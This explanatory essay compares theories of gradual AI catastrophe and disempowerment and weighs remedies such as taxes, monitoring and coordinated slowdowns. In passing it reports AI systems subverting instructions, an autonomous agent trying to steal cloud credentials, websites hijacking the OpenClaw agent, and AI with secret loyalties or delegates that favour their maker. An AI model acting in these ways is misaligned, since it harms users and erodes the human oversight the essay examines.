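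Lawmakers also use AI. *Who's in Charge?* mentions signs that British members of parliament use it to help write speeches. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. People kept the power to decide, because the councillor who proposed the law had chosen its aim and his colleagues could have voted it down. They would have had less of that power if they had also relied on ChatGPT to explain the bill and recommend a vote.

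### Telling help from displacement

According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of economic output that comes from AI, how much large firms rely on AI for important decisions, how much culture it creates, and how much governments and courts use it. For AI research itself, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes recording the share of the budget spent on capital instead of labour, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Anthropic (2026) already estimates how much autonomy users give Claude and how often Claude succeeds.

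Most of these measures count what AI does, so they would rise whether AI was helping people or displacing them. If a minister uses AI to read ten times as many letters from the public and changes policy as a result, both AI and the public have gained a larger role in government. A measure of human influence would have to test whether outcomes still change when people want something different.

| Link in the argument | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
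|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Some, for young people in exposed jobs, but disputed | Hiring at similar firms that adopt AI at different times |
| Supervisors lose control | Mostly arguments, and figures from one company | How many deliberately planted errors they catch |
| People give up personal decisions | Rare but real cases | The same people's choices with and without AI, over several years |
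| Institutions stop responding to people | No direct measurement in these studies | Whether votes, complaints and strikes change decisions as much as before |

Researchers could begin with the planted errors, since any firm where people approve AI's work could run the test. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of the errors one year and 60 per cent the next, they would be losing control even if their job titles, pay and formal right to reject the work had stayed the same. The firm would also need to record what happened after reviewers objected, because a reviewer whom managers routinely overrule has little influence, however many errors she catches.

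## How the two accounts differ and how they combine

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in blackouts, riots and wars that nobody could overlook, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might go unnoticed. For example, a firm whose reviewers catch fewer errors each year might still report record profits, and its customers might notice nothing. The two accounts also differ in several other ways.

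| | Gradual collapse with attackers | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Criminals, propagandists and hostile states, alongside ordinary firms and governments | Firms, governments and individuals |
| What drives them | Money, power and hostility, as well as ordinary incentives | Lower costs, growth, security and convenience |
| What accumulates | Fragility, including distrust and weak defences | Work and decisions that no longer need people |
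| Is a trigger necessary? | Yes, a cyberattack in the scenario | No |
| End state | Economies and governments stop working | Institutions may work well, but people can't change what they do |
| Who is responsible | Attackers, and those who left them an opening | So many people that replacing any one of them would change little |
| What an observer would see | More incidents and slower recovery, then a sudden collapse | Growth and normal elections, while votes, strikes and complaints achieve less |

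The column on collapse describes Kasirzadeh's scenario. Her hypothesis is broader and could also fit a collapse without attackers, as in a banking crisis.

### Breakdown or a society that runs without people

In a collapse, a hospital closes because it has no electricity. Under disempowerment, the same hospital may treat its patients better than ever, but neither they nor the health minister can change how it decides whom to treat first. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but real power has moved to automated processes that operate whether or not people take part.

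The two accounts also treat collapse differently. For Kasirzadeh it is the catastrophe, while for Kulveit and colleagues the possibility of collapse has limited how badly a society could treat people, and for how long. They point out that even the cruellest societies have depended on human workers, and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that limit by keeping a society running even when it fails to meet those needs.

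The two endings partly exclude each other. Firms and ministries will mostly hand work to AI that is reliable, so frequent blackouts would slow the handover and might make human clerks and engineers valuable again. A society could still suffer one and then the other, for instance if it handed over its power grid and courts and then found that nobody remembered how to run them without AI.

Disempowerment would probably be harder to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday AI use attract less attention than a catastrophic event because they can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a rule.

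Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include feedback that makes harm worse but omit feedback that holds it back, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause social upheaval before AI can do what people fear.

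This criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and people in her account resist surveillance. But neither account explains in much detail why resistance would keep failing. Resistance also might not make the future safer, since the major social conflict Jedlička expects could itself do a lot of damage.

### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales puts harm from attackers and harm from ordinary incentives into one model. He assumes three things about the coming decades without defending them. The first is that power stays divided among many people and institutions, so nobody can safely defy the rest of the world. The second is that change is fast, but people can still respond to it. The third is that AI agents become common without becoming insatiable like the paperclip maximiser or using wildly unexpected strategies to reach harmless-looking goals.

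The assumption about AI agents looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Claude models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests. But those models had instructions to attack, so their strategy was less surprising than their choice of target.

Given these assumptions, Bales makes three claims:

1. HARMS: AI will cause several different kinds of harm.
2. INTERACTION: together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
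3. CATASTROPHE: the combined harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

HARMS is the safest claim. Bales discusses four kinds of misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons) and three harms that need no attacker (accidents, falling wages or employment, and concentrated wealth and power). He counts harms as separate only where this is natural and useful, so disinformation on two different days counts as one harm.

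When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he called language models' hacking abilities rudimentary. By December 2026 the AI company Perplexity was blocking an autonomous AI agent trying to steal its cloud credentials, and related attacks had obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The evidence is weaker for job losses, on which American and Danish data differ, and for disinformation, most of which has found few readers, but HARMS doesn't require all seven to happen.

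It also doesn't require AI to do more harm than good. Suppose AI causes 50 extra break-ins a year and prevents 80. The 50 break-ins are still harms, even though there are 30 fewer break-ins overall. Bales deliberately sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence, and acknowledges that a full evaluation would have to show that these benefits don't prevent the harms he describes.

Bales's main argument for INTERACTION is that some harms weaken a society's ability to respond to others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they might not notice the damage or have much reason to repair it. False information could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

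The effect of repeated emergencies is the easiest to demonstrate. Suppose a government's emergency teams can deal with ten incidents a month. They could handle either eight cyberattacks or five accidental failures a month without a backlog. If they face both, three incidents a month go unrepaired, and the backlog reaches 36 after a year. Similarly, COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at peak times.

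The effect of false information has less support. The eight-week chatbot experiment showed little sign of it, and nobody has measured it across a whole society over many years.

Harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales grants that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which might prevent other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. He leaves these possibilities out to explore how things could go badly wrong. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't establish that harmful interactions would outweigh helpful ones.

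Bales acknowledges that CATASTROPHE is the most speculative claim and suggests three ways it could come true. A few people, companies or states could end up with nearly all the power. Control could pass to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue poor measures of success, such as economic output at the expense of wellbeing. Or AI could take over more easily, because systems that already ran most institutions would need less ability to seize the rest. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America, namely that one strike could capture much of the power where it was concentrated.

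None of these three endings is the general collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. In Bales's model, attackers mostly help bring about a world that somebody or something still controls, though he notes that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

However, a dictatorship needs a strong state, and a polycrisis weakens states. Bales replies that a state could weaken first, making a coup possible, or that some states could weaken while others grew stronger. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument.

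Permanence is a larger problem, as it was for Kasirzadeh. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that calling concentrated power a catastrophe requires explaining how it becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Bales offers some reasons why correction might fail: elites may benefit from the situation, groups that give up AI may lose to rivals, and people may no longer have the skills to find the cause. These are good reasons to expect correction to be slow and difficult, but they don't show that it would never succeed.

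CATASTROPHE could be true even if the interactions made no difference. If one engineered germ killed nearly everyone during a decade of other troubles, the combined harm would be catastrophic, but the germ alone would have been enough to make it so. Bales allows for this in a footnote, though he concentrates on cases where interactions matter.

He argues only that the model is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his approach to NASA's space mission planning, which examines failures that could happen without proving that any will. The model meets this modest standard. It doesn't estimate how likely a polycrisis is, and leaving out the benefits would bias any estimate upwards.

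### How competition helps attackers

Competition can push firms to release insecure products, which attackers then exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Firms also have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace.

People inside and outside the industry expect this to happen. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes a warning from the information company Wolters Kluwer that some vendors may be tempted to cut corners to stay competitive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant predicted that firms would release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable. Neither statement describes the observed conduct of a particular firm.

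OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a person's own computer, is the clearest recent case of an AI product that exposed its users to attack. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that people adopted it rapidly after its release in November 2025. According to IBM, one flaw let malicious websites hijack the agent, and criminals ran a malware campaign through its collection of add-ons. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that a malicious add-on can do unusual damage because OpenClaw can run commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw's developers fixed the known flaws quickly, but many people kept using older versions, which SecurityWeek reported attackers were still exploiting.

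OpenClaw is better evidence of haste than of competition between firms, since it was a hobbyist experiment. Goldman (2026) reports that security experts saw it as a preview of systems that companies would later feel pressure to deploy. That pressure was already visible by the end of February, when OpenAI had taken on OpenClaw and Olson (2026), in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as racing to build agents while still struggling to make them secure.

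Uber's disabled emergency brake is a clearer example of competition overriding safety, but no attacker was involved. A complete example would need a firm's records showing that it knowingly released a flawed product to keep up with a rival, and evidence that criminals then exploited the flaw.

### How attacks encourage automation and surveillance

AI helps attackers exploit new flaws faster, so a defender who waits for a person to approve each response may act too late. In a survey of 500 leaders by the security firm Intruder, 55 per cent said they used AI for penetration testing, or attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses (The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026)). This is weak evidence that people are losing influence, because Intruder sells security testing and a company can automate its tests while people still decide what to fix.

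Attackers also give institutions a reason to distrust human judgement. A fraudster can trick a clerk into approving a payment, but not if payments no longer need the clerk's approval. This makes it easier to understand Kulveit and colleagues' fear that states will treat human decisions as a security risk, because those decisions sometimes would be one.

The danger is greatest in the police and the army, where people can refuse orders. A government might automate them to defend against drones or terrorists, and so remove the officers who would have refused to fire on a crowd. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in steps too subtle for people to notice before they have given up their authority.

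The link between attacks and surveillance is older than modern AI. PRISM, an American programme that Kasirzadeh lists among the early warning signs, collected people's data from internet companies. It grew out of the expansion of surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and voters couldn't object to it until a leak revealed it in 2013. They then regained some influence, and in 2015 Congress ended a related programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk.

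Automated defence could in turn make a breakdown more likely, because firms that rely on the same AI model can fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models in their own software.

### Gathering power step by step

Fear of attack and dependence on AI can also help people who want power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a fictional example in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid that China will catch up, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

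By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president tries to stop a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize power openly, but they no longer need to because they control nearly everything that other council members read.

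This story doesn't fit either account neatly. Nothing breaks down, and the American economy triples in size. But unlike in gradual disempowerment, somebody wants the result, and a few people gain influence while everyone else loses it. The story still draws on both accounts, because fear of a hostile rival justifies the secrecy and automation makes ordinary people's work and taxes less important to the state.

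*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make a deliberate seizure of power easier: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. In the past, anyone seizing power needed many human helpers, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. A loyal AI workforce would remove much of this obstacle.

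Deliberate and unplanned concentrations of power are hard to separate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* allows for an oligarchy that nobody planned, and Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Qureshi, points to gradual processes as well as deliberate power grabs. 80,000 Hours expects the two to reinforce each other, because wealth buys political influence, political power helps people control information, and a misinformed public is less able to object. An executive in the story might believe at each step that the company was protecting the country, and start trying to keep power only after acquiring it.

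No leader has yet taken over a country with AI in this way. The nearest documented cases involve spyware. Kasirzadeh cites the surveillance of politicians and activists in Greece and Poland, as well as a 2024 European Parliament report with many examples of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. But spying on opponents did not stop Polish voters from removing the governing party in 2023, and parliament then opened an inquiry into the spyware.

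There are other reasons to doubt the story. 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now and could lose out to rivals. Democracies seldom turn into dictatorships, and coups almost never happen in mature ones. The story also depends heavily on two companies keeping better systems than everyone else for years. If many companies offered similarly capable AI, ordinary people and rival politicians could use it too.

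### Removing attackers from a mixed scenario

Removing intentional threat actors from Bales's model eliminates cyberattacks, the deliberate use of weapons and most disinformation, but leaves accidents, job losses and concentrated wealth. Institutions would face fewer emergencies, but inequality could still weaken them, and firms would still hand decisions to AI. The remaining risk looks much like gradual disempowerment.

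Whether this reduced scenario still ends in catastrophe depends on how quickly people undo the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose control over 2 per cent of society's important decisions each year because of competition, and another 3 per cent because attacks lead to more automation and surveillance. The loss becomes permanent at 60 per cent. Meanwhile, people win back some control through new laws, court cases and protests.

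| Control won back each year | Time to permanent loss with attackers | Time to permanent loss without attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 30 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 60 years |
| 3% | 30 years | Never |
| 5% or more | Never | Never |

Attackers are necessary for the catastrophe if people win back 3 per cent a year, but the same attackers only speed it up if people win back 1 per cent or nothing. This supports Jedlička's criticism, because we cannot know how much attackers matter in a scenario that leaves out resistance.

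A delay can also be valuable. In the row where people win back 1 per cent a year, removing the attackers gives them 45 more years. If they used that time to make their laws and courts more effective, they could escape permanently.

Attackers might also affect only the timing of a collapse. If a fragile society has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident big enough to bring it down, it will last ten years on average. If attackers raise the yearly chance to 50 per cent, it will last two years on average. Without attackers it would still collapse eventually, unless it became less fragile.

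The American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 may have been a case of this kind. Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Traders had spent years automating their work. Then, in less than half an hour, one large sell order and the wave of automated selling that followed erased almost $1 trillion in market value, and prices rebounded. American authorities later prosecuted a trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. The market might have crashed without him, on that day or another, because the trading programs would still have reacted to one another.

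In the Apex story, the result depends on whether the executives count as threat actors. If the test removes them, automation could still concentrate wealth, and voters could still lose much of their influence. But executives who had never sought power would have less reason to hold on to it by blocking a new tax or postponing an election. 80,000 Hours expects that people who do seek power will entrench themselves and use AI to protect their position. Deliberate action may therefore not be necessary for people to lose influence, but it is one of the better explanations of why they might never get it back.

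## How the build-up of harm could be noticed and stopped

How far a slow catastrophe progresses depends partly on how strongly people resist it, and Jedlička thinks both accounts neglect this. For example, if a firm automates its workers' jobs and the workers then vote for a party that taxes automation, their vote is negative feedback.

Kasirzadeh mentions this kind of feedback in a footnote, where she asks what early signs might show that a system is nearing the threshold where negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. So she expects the checks to exist and eventually to fail. But she doesn't explain what they are or how strong they might be, which Jedlička tries to do.

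### How people push back

People respond to what they think AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. If a company blames AI for layoffs caused by its own bad decisions, voters may turn against AI. Jedlička calls this interpretation. It can also work in AI's favour, when people credit AI with prosperity that had other causes.

Opinions start to matter politically when people organise around them. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička points out that the workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. But people whose jobs depend on AI companies can organise too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that defends the technology against a movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it.

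Early choices can also become hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. In 1846 the British parliament chose a standard distance between rails, and railways have followed it ever since. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether developers publish their models for anyone to download, to last in a similar way. Lock-in is an odd item on a list of things the gradual accounts neglect, because it could equally support those accounts. For example, a ministry that had rebuilt all its procedures around AI would find it expensive to go back.

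Differences between countries are a better reason to doubt that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of employment protection and social security, which might soften the loss of jobs. China's government can control both how companies deploy AI and what people read about it. The United States has left much more to its companies. People in one country might therefore lose influence while people in another keep it, at least for a time.

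Jedlička's last group of mechanisms is psychological. According to reactance theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom want to get it back, so an AI system that keeps telling people what to do might provoke them to resist it. Attachment could have the opposite effect. In one study that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away. People who grew up with more capable machines might be reluctant to see anyone restrict those machines.

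Most of these mechanisms can either slow or speed up the spread of AI. They support Jedlička's main conclusion, that the future could go in many directions, better than they support the hope that society will correct itself.

### A social singularity

People might also react to advanced AI before it arrives. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so abruptly that it transforms the world. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting such an advance. The reaction has to go beyond ordinary protest and redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it. For example, a parliament might take over the country's data centres during a panic about mass unemployment while unemployment is still low.

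On this view, people who act on a prediction can stop it from coming true. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* told a general audience that researchers thought the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment was now. If enough people acted on the warning, the disempowerment might never happen, and that would not show that Kulveit and colleagues had been wrong about the danger.

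The idea is hard to test. Jedlička says that the timing of a social singularity is difficult to predict, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Ten years without unrest would therefore be consistent with both views. The outcome of the unrest is also uncertain, because a government that crushed an uprising might entrench the existing order for decades.

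### From the Luddites to 2026

Jedlička's main historical example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mill owners went on mechanising. The example is good evidence that people resist technologies that threaten their living, though it gives little reason to expect them to succeed.

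The Swing Riots, which began in 1830, are a more encouraging case. Farm workers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, and the authorities punished them harshly. But *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), by the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The following year parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave more people the vote, though most farm labourers did not get it until 1884. A correction this slow would come too late if AI removed people's influence within a decade or two.

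Resistance to AI in 2026 has mostly happened through institutions. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These decisions are evidence against the idea that society is passive, because two very large institutions refused a popular technology. But a public school, unlike a firm, doesn't risk bankruptcy if its neighbors use AI, so the bans are weak evidence of what firms would do. Students can also keep using chatbots at home.

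In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on Californian law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. This fits Jedlička's idea well, because people are already trying to stop AI development out of fear of what AI might become. If a court granted the request and the companies complied, that would be much stronger evidence of a working check.

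### Would resistance still work?

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI would make a revolt less likely to succeed. Governments have always had to worry that people would rise up, and that soldiers and police would refuse to stop them. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to disperse, and the tsar fell within days. A state with advanced surveillance might foresee a protest and break it up before it grew, and it could use autonomous weapons in place of soldiers who might change sides. Revolts against human soldiers can still fail, as the Luddites' did, but replacing the soldiers would remove the chance of their defecting, which has sometimes mattered a great deal.

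Their other reply is that those who abstain lose out to competitors. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition puts pressure on that decision. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least control.

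How serious this is depends on how much growth a country loses by restricting AI. Suppose two neighbouring countries start with equal economies. One restricts AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 5 per cent. After twenty years the cautious country's share of their combined output has fallen from 50 to 36 per cent, even though its own economy has grown by about 49 per cent. It could keep its restrictions if its neighbour left it alone and its voters didn't mind being overtaken. If the neighbour turned its lead into military power, the cautious country might not survive.

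Two kinds of evidence would help decide between these views. The first is whether restrictions last once they put the people who keep them at a disadvantage. If a city kept its school ban after nearby districts using AI began to get better results, that would support Jedlička's view. Dropping the ban although most parents still wanted it would support the view of Kulveit and colleagues. The second is whether protests of a given size still win concessions after a government automates its policing. The best test would compare the same places before and after the change, because governments that buy a lot of surveillance equipment may already have been less responsive.

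### Stopping attackers

The most direct remedies for deliberate harm make attacks harder or less rewarding. Better security does the first and works against attackers whom nobody can identify. Deterrence does the second, but it requires attribution, which means finding out who was responsible. If a gang expects to gain G from an attack, and would lose L if caught, then an attack stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, q, is high enough that

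q × L > G

A gang that stands to gain £1 million and lose £10 million would need to face more than a 10 per cent chance of capture to be deterred. AI companies can help identify attackers who use their services, because they can see account activity. They can't do this when attackers download a model and run it on private computers.

Bostrom (2019) thinks deterrence fails against the people he worries about most, who would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. Restricting access can stop some of them, and it works best when a technology is new and still needs rare skills or equipment. For instance, laboratories could screen job applicants, and suppliers could check who buys dangerous biological materials. Restrictions work badly once the ingredients are widely available. Censoring the knowledge is at best a stopgap, because someone else may discover it independently.

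Reducing the number of people who want to do harm would achieve surprisingly little in such a case. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose a disaster requires somewhere between one willing attacker and a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, and a million willing attackers exist. Halving them reduces the chance of disaster from certainty to

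log(500,000) / log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. The reason is that most of the possibilities require far fewer than 500,000 people.

This arithmetic applies to a technology so destructive that the outcome depends only on whether enough people use it. When harm accumulates slowly, stopping some of the attackers can still help. If ransomware gangs wear a society down by attacking hospitals month after month, arresting half of the gangs might prevent about half of the attacks and give the hospitals time to recover. Ordinary police work is therefore more useful against accumulative risk than against the disasters Bostrom describes.

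For those disasters, Bostrom considers a far more drastic remedy, which he calls preventive policing. A state would watch everybody closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, people wear a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

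Policing inside a country can't stop governments that are themselves the attackers, so Bostrom adds global governance, an authority able to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. He doesn't expect it to appear just because the danger is obvious. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both knew the risk of nuclear weapons, but by 1986 they had some 70,000 warheads between them, and decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament.

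Bostrom claims only that certain dangers provide a reason for either remedy, not that either would be good overall. That reason is weaker for most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Bostrom acknowledges that when damage builds up slowly, as with greenhouse gases, the authorities can punish people afterwards and tolerate a few escaping punishment. Much the same is true of fraud and fake news sites. Near-perfect prevention would be necessary only for an attack that could ruin a healthy society by itself.

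### Changing the incentives

Arresting people won't help when the harm comes from firms cutting costs and officials saving time. Asking everyone to show restraint is unlikely to be enough either. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt enough people. If people became more altruistic and it took 2 per cent to tempt them, that would avert disaster only where the saving fell between those two figures. British officials who tried an AI assistant thought it saved them 26 minutes a day, which is about 6 per cent of a normal working day and more than either figure.

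Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedies: measuring the loss of human influence, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole societal systems with what people want.

The second category includes progressive taxes on revenue from AI. Governments could share out the money or use it to subsidise human work in important areas. Taxes are much better suited to supporting people than to saving their jobs. If AI can do an hour of work for 50 pence, a tax would have to add £14.50, a rate of 2,900 per cent, to match the cost of a person paid £15. A far lower tax could still raise a great deal of money if AI did most of the work.

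Sharing out the money creates the problem of shifted burdens, since people who have lost their wages come to depend on the state. Alaska is a small example. It has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Giving citizens their own shares in AI companies might protect them better than a payment that politicians set each year. Governments can seize shares too, but they would probably meet more opposition.

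Laws can also require people to make certain decisions, or bar AI systems from owning assets. But the more a rule costs firms, the stronger their motive to evade it. The formula for deterring a gang also applies to firms, although inspectors at least know where to find a firm. If human review costs a firm £2 million a year and the fine for skipping it is £10 million, inspectors need a better than 20 per cent chance of noticing to deter it. A firm can also obey the rule on paper by paying someone to approve a thousand decisions an hour, so the law would have to give reviewers enough time and the power to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work poorly unless many countries adopt them.

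Their third category is more ambitious. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. A tenant's delegate might read a 400-page planning application overnight and lodge an objection before the deadline. Such delegates could give ordinary people help that only companies can afford now. But a delegate would weaken the tenant's position if it quietly favoured the firm that made it, or if she stopped forming any view of her own.

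Better forecasting could also help people object in time. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will happen if, say, a certain law passes, and they get their money back if it doesn't. The prices give voters an estimate of the law's effects before it takes effect. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that letting voters decide policy directly might leave a society more exposed to harmful changes in culture, because whatever persuaded the public would quickly become policy.

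The fourth category of response in *Gradual Disempowerment*, "ecosystem alignment", is more a research programme than a remedy. It would study how to keep a society of interacting people and AI systems guided by human values. According to the paper, nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society or a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

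An agreement among competitors to slow down would remove the pressure to race. Suppose two AI companies would each earn £8 billion if both slowed down and £6 billion if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would earn £2 billion and its rival £10 billion. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so without an agreement both race and earn £6 billion each instead of £8 billion. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

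On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

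The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they oppose an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". In the example with two companies, each would be free to slow down alone and earn £2 billion, but not to agree with its rival that both will slow down and earn £8 billion. Whether public statements made on the same day amount to an agreement is a question for the court, but the prospect of a lawsuit could discourage companies from even discussing the subject.

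Antitrust law still serves a good purpose here, because companies that agreed to hold back their products could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and thinks private deals between profit-seeking companies would make this more likely. The two sides of the case share some fears but disagree about who should be trusted to act on them.

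A government could solve the legal problem by setting the pace itself or by letting companies hold certain conversations. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for talks about safety. Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for either. The political obstacles look larger than the legal ones. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Even if the US government changed its position, Chinese developers would be outside the agreement unless their government joined it.

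### Resilience and monitoring

Some measures help whether the harm comes from attackers or from ordinary incentives. A hospital could spend one day every few months working without its AI systems. Its staff would then cope better if criminals shut those systems down, and they would keep the skills they need to replace a system that no longer served their patients. Backup equipment alone would help during an attack but would not maintain those skills, and if the backup were another AI system, it might make the hospital more dependent on AI. Practice days cost money, so a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to skip them unless a regulator required them.

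Kasirzadeh proposes distributed monitoring to notice harm as it builds up. Separate bodies would watch particular sectors, share their findings, and look for signs that the combined damage was nearing a dangerous threshold, much as financial regulators try to track risks to the whole banking system. She also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans, to deal with decisive risks.

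Sharing information between oversight bodies matters more than the number of bodies. For example, the regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies might each discover that a third of their organisations rely on the same AI model. Each might find this acceptable, since two thirds of its own sector would keep working if the model failed. Only someone who saw all three reports would realise that one fault could disrupt medicine, payments and electricity at once. Kasirzadeh thinks the present approach leaves such gaps because the people who assess social harms from AI rarely work with those who assess catastrophic ones.

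Banking also shows the limits of monitoring. Before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, financial regulators had far better data than anyone has on AI and society, and most of them still missed the danger. Early warning signals, such as slower recovery from small shocks, can fail or raise false alarms.

Monitoring for disempowerment would need its own measures, because a country could do well on every measure of resilience while disempowerment got steadily worse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws are becoming, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

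None of this reduces the danger unless somebody acts on the results, as Bostrom points out about risk assessment in general. Agreeing on the response beforehand would help. For instance, a government might decide that it would automatically release money for backup systems if hospitals' average recovery time doubled.

### When remedies conflict

Several of these remedies would reduce one kind of risk and increase another.

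| Remedy | What it could reduce | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Attacks that people plan in secret | The state's power to ignore or suppress its citizens |
| Restricted access to the strongest AI | Misuse by criminals | Concentration of power among those who keep access |
| Automated cyber defence | Attacks too fast for people to stop | Dependence on AI, and failures that many organisations share |
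| Taxes on AI revenue | Poverty after people lose their wages | The state's dependence on AI companies |
| Agreements between rivals to slow down | Pressure to release unsafe systems | The power of a few companies to limit competition |

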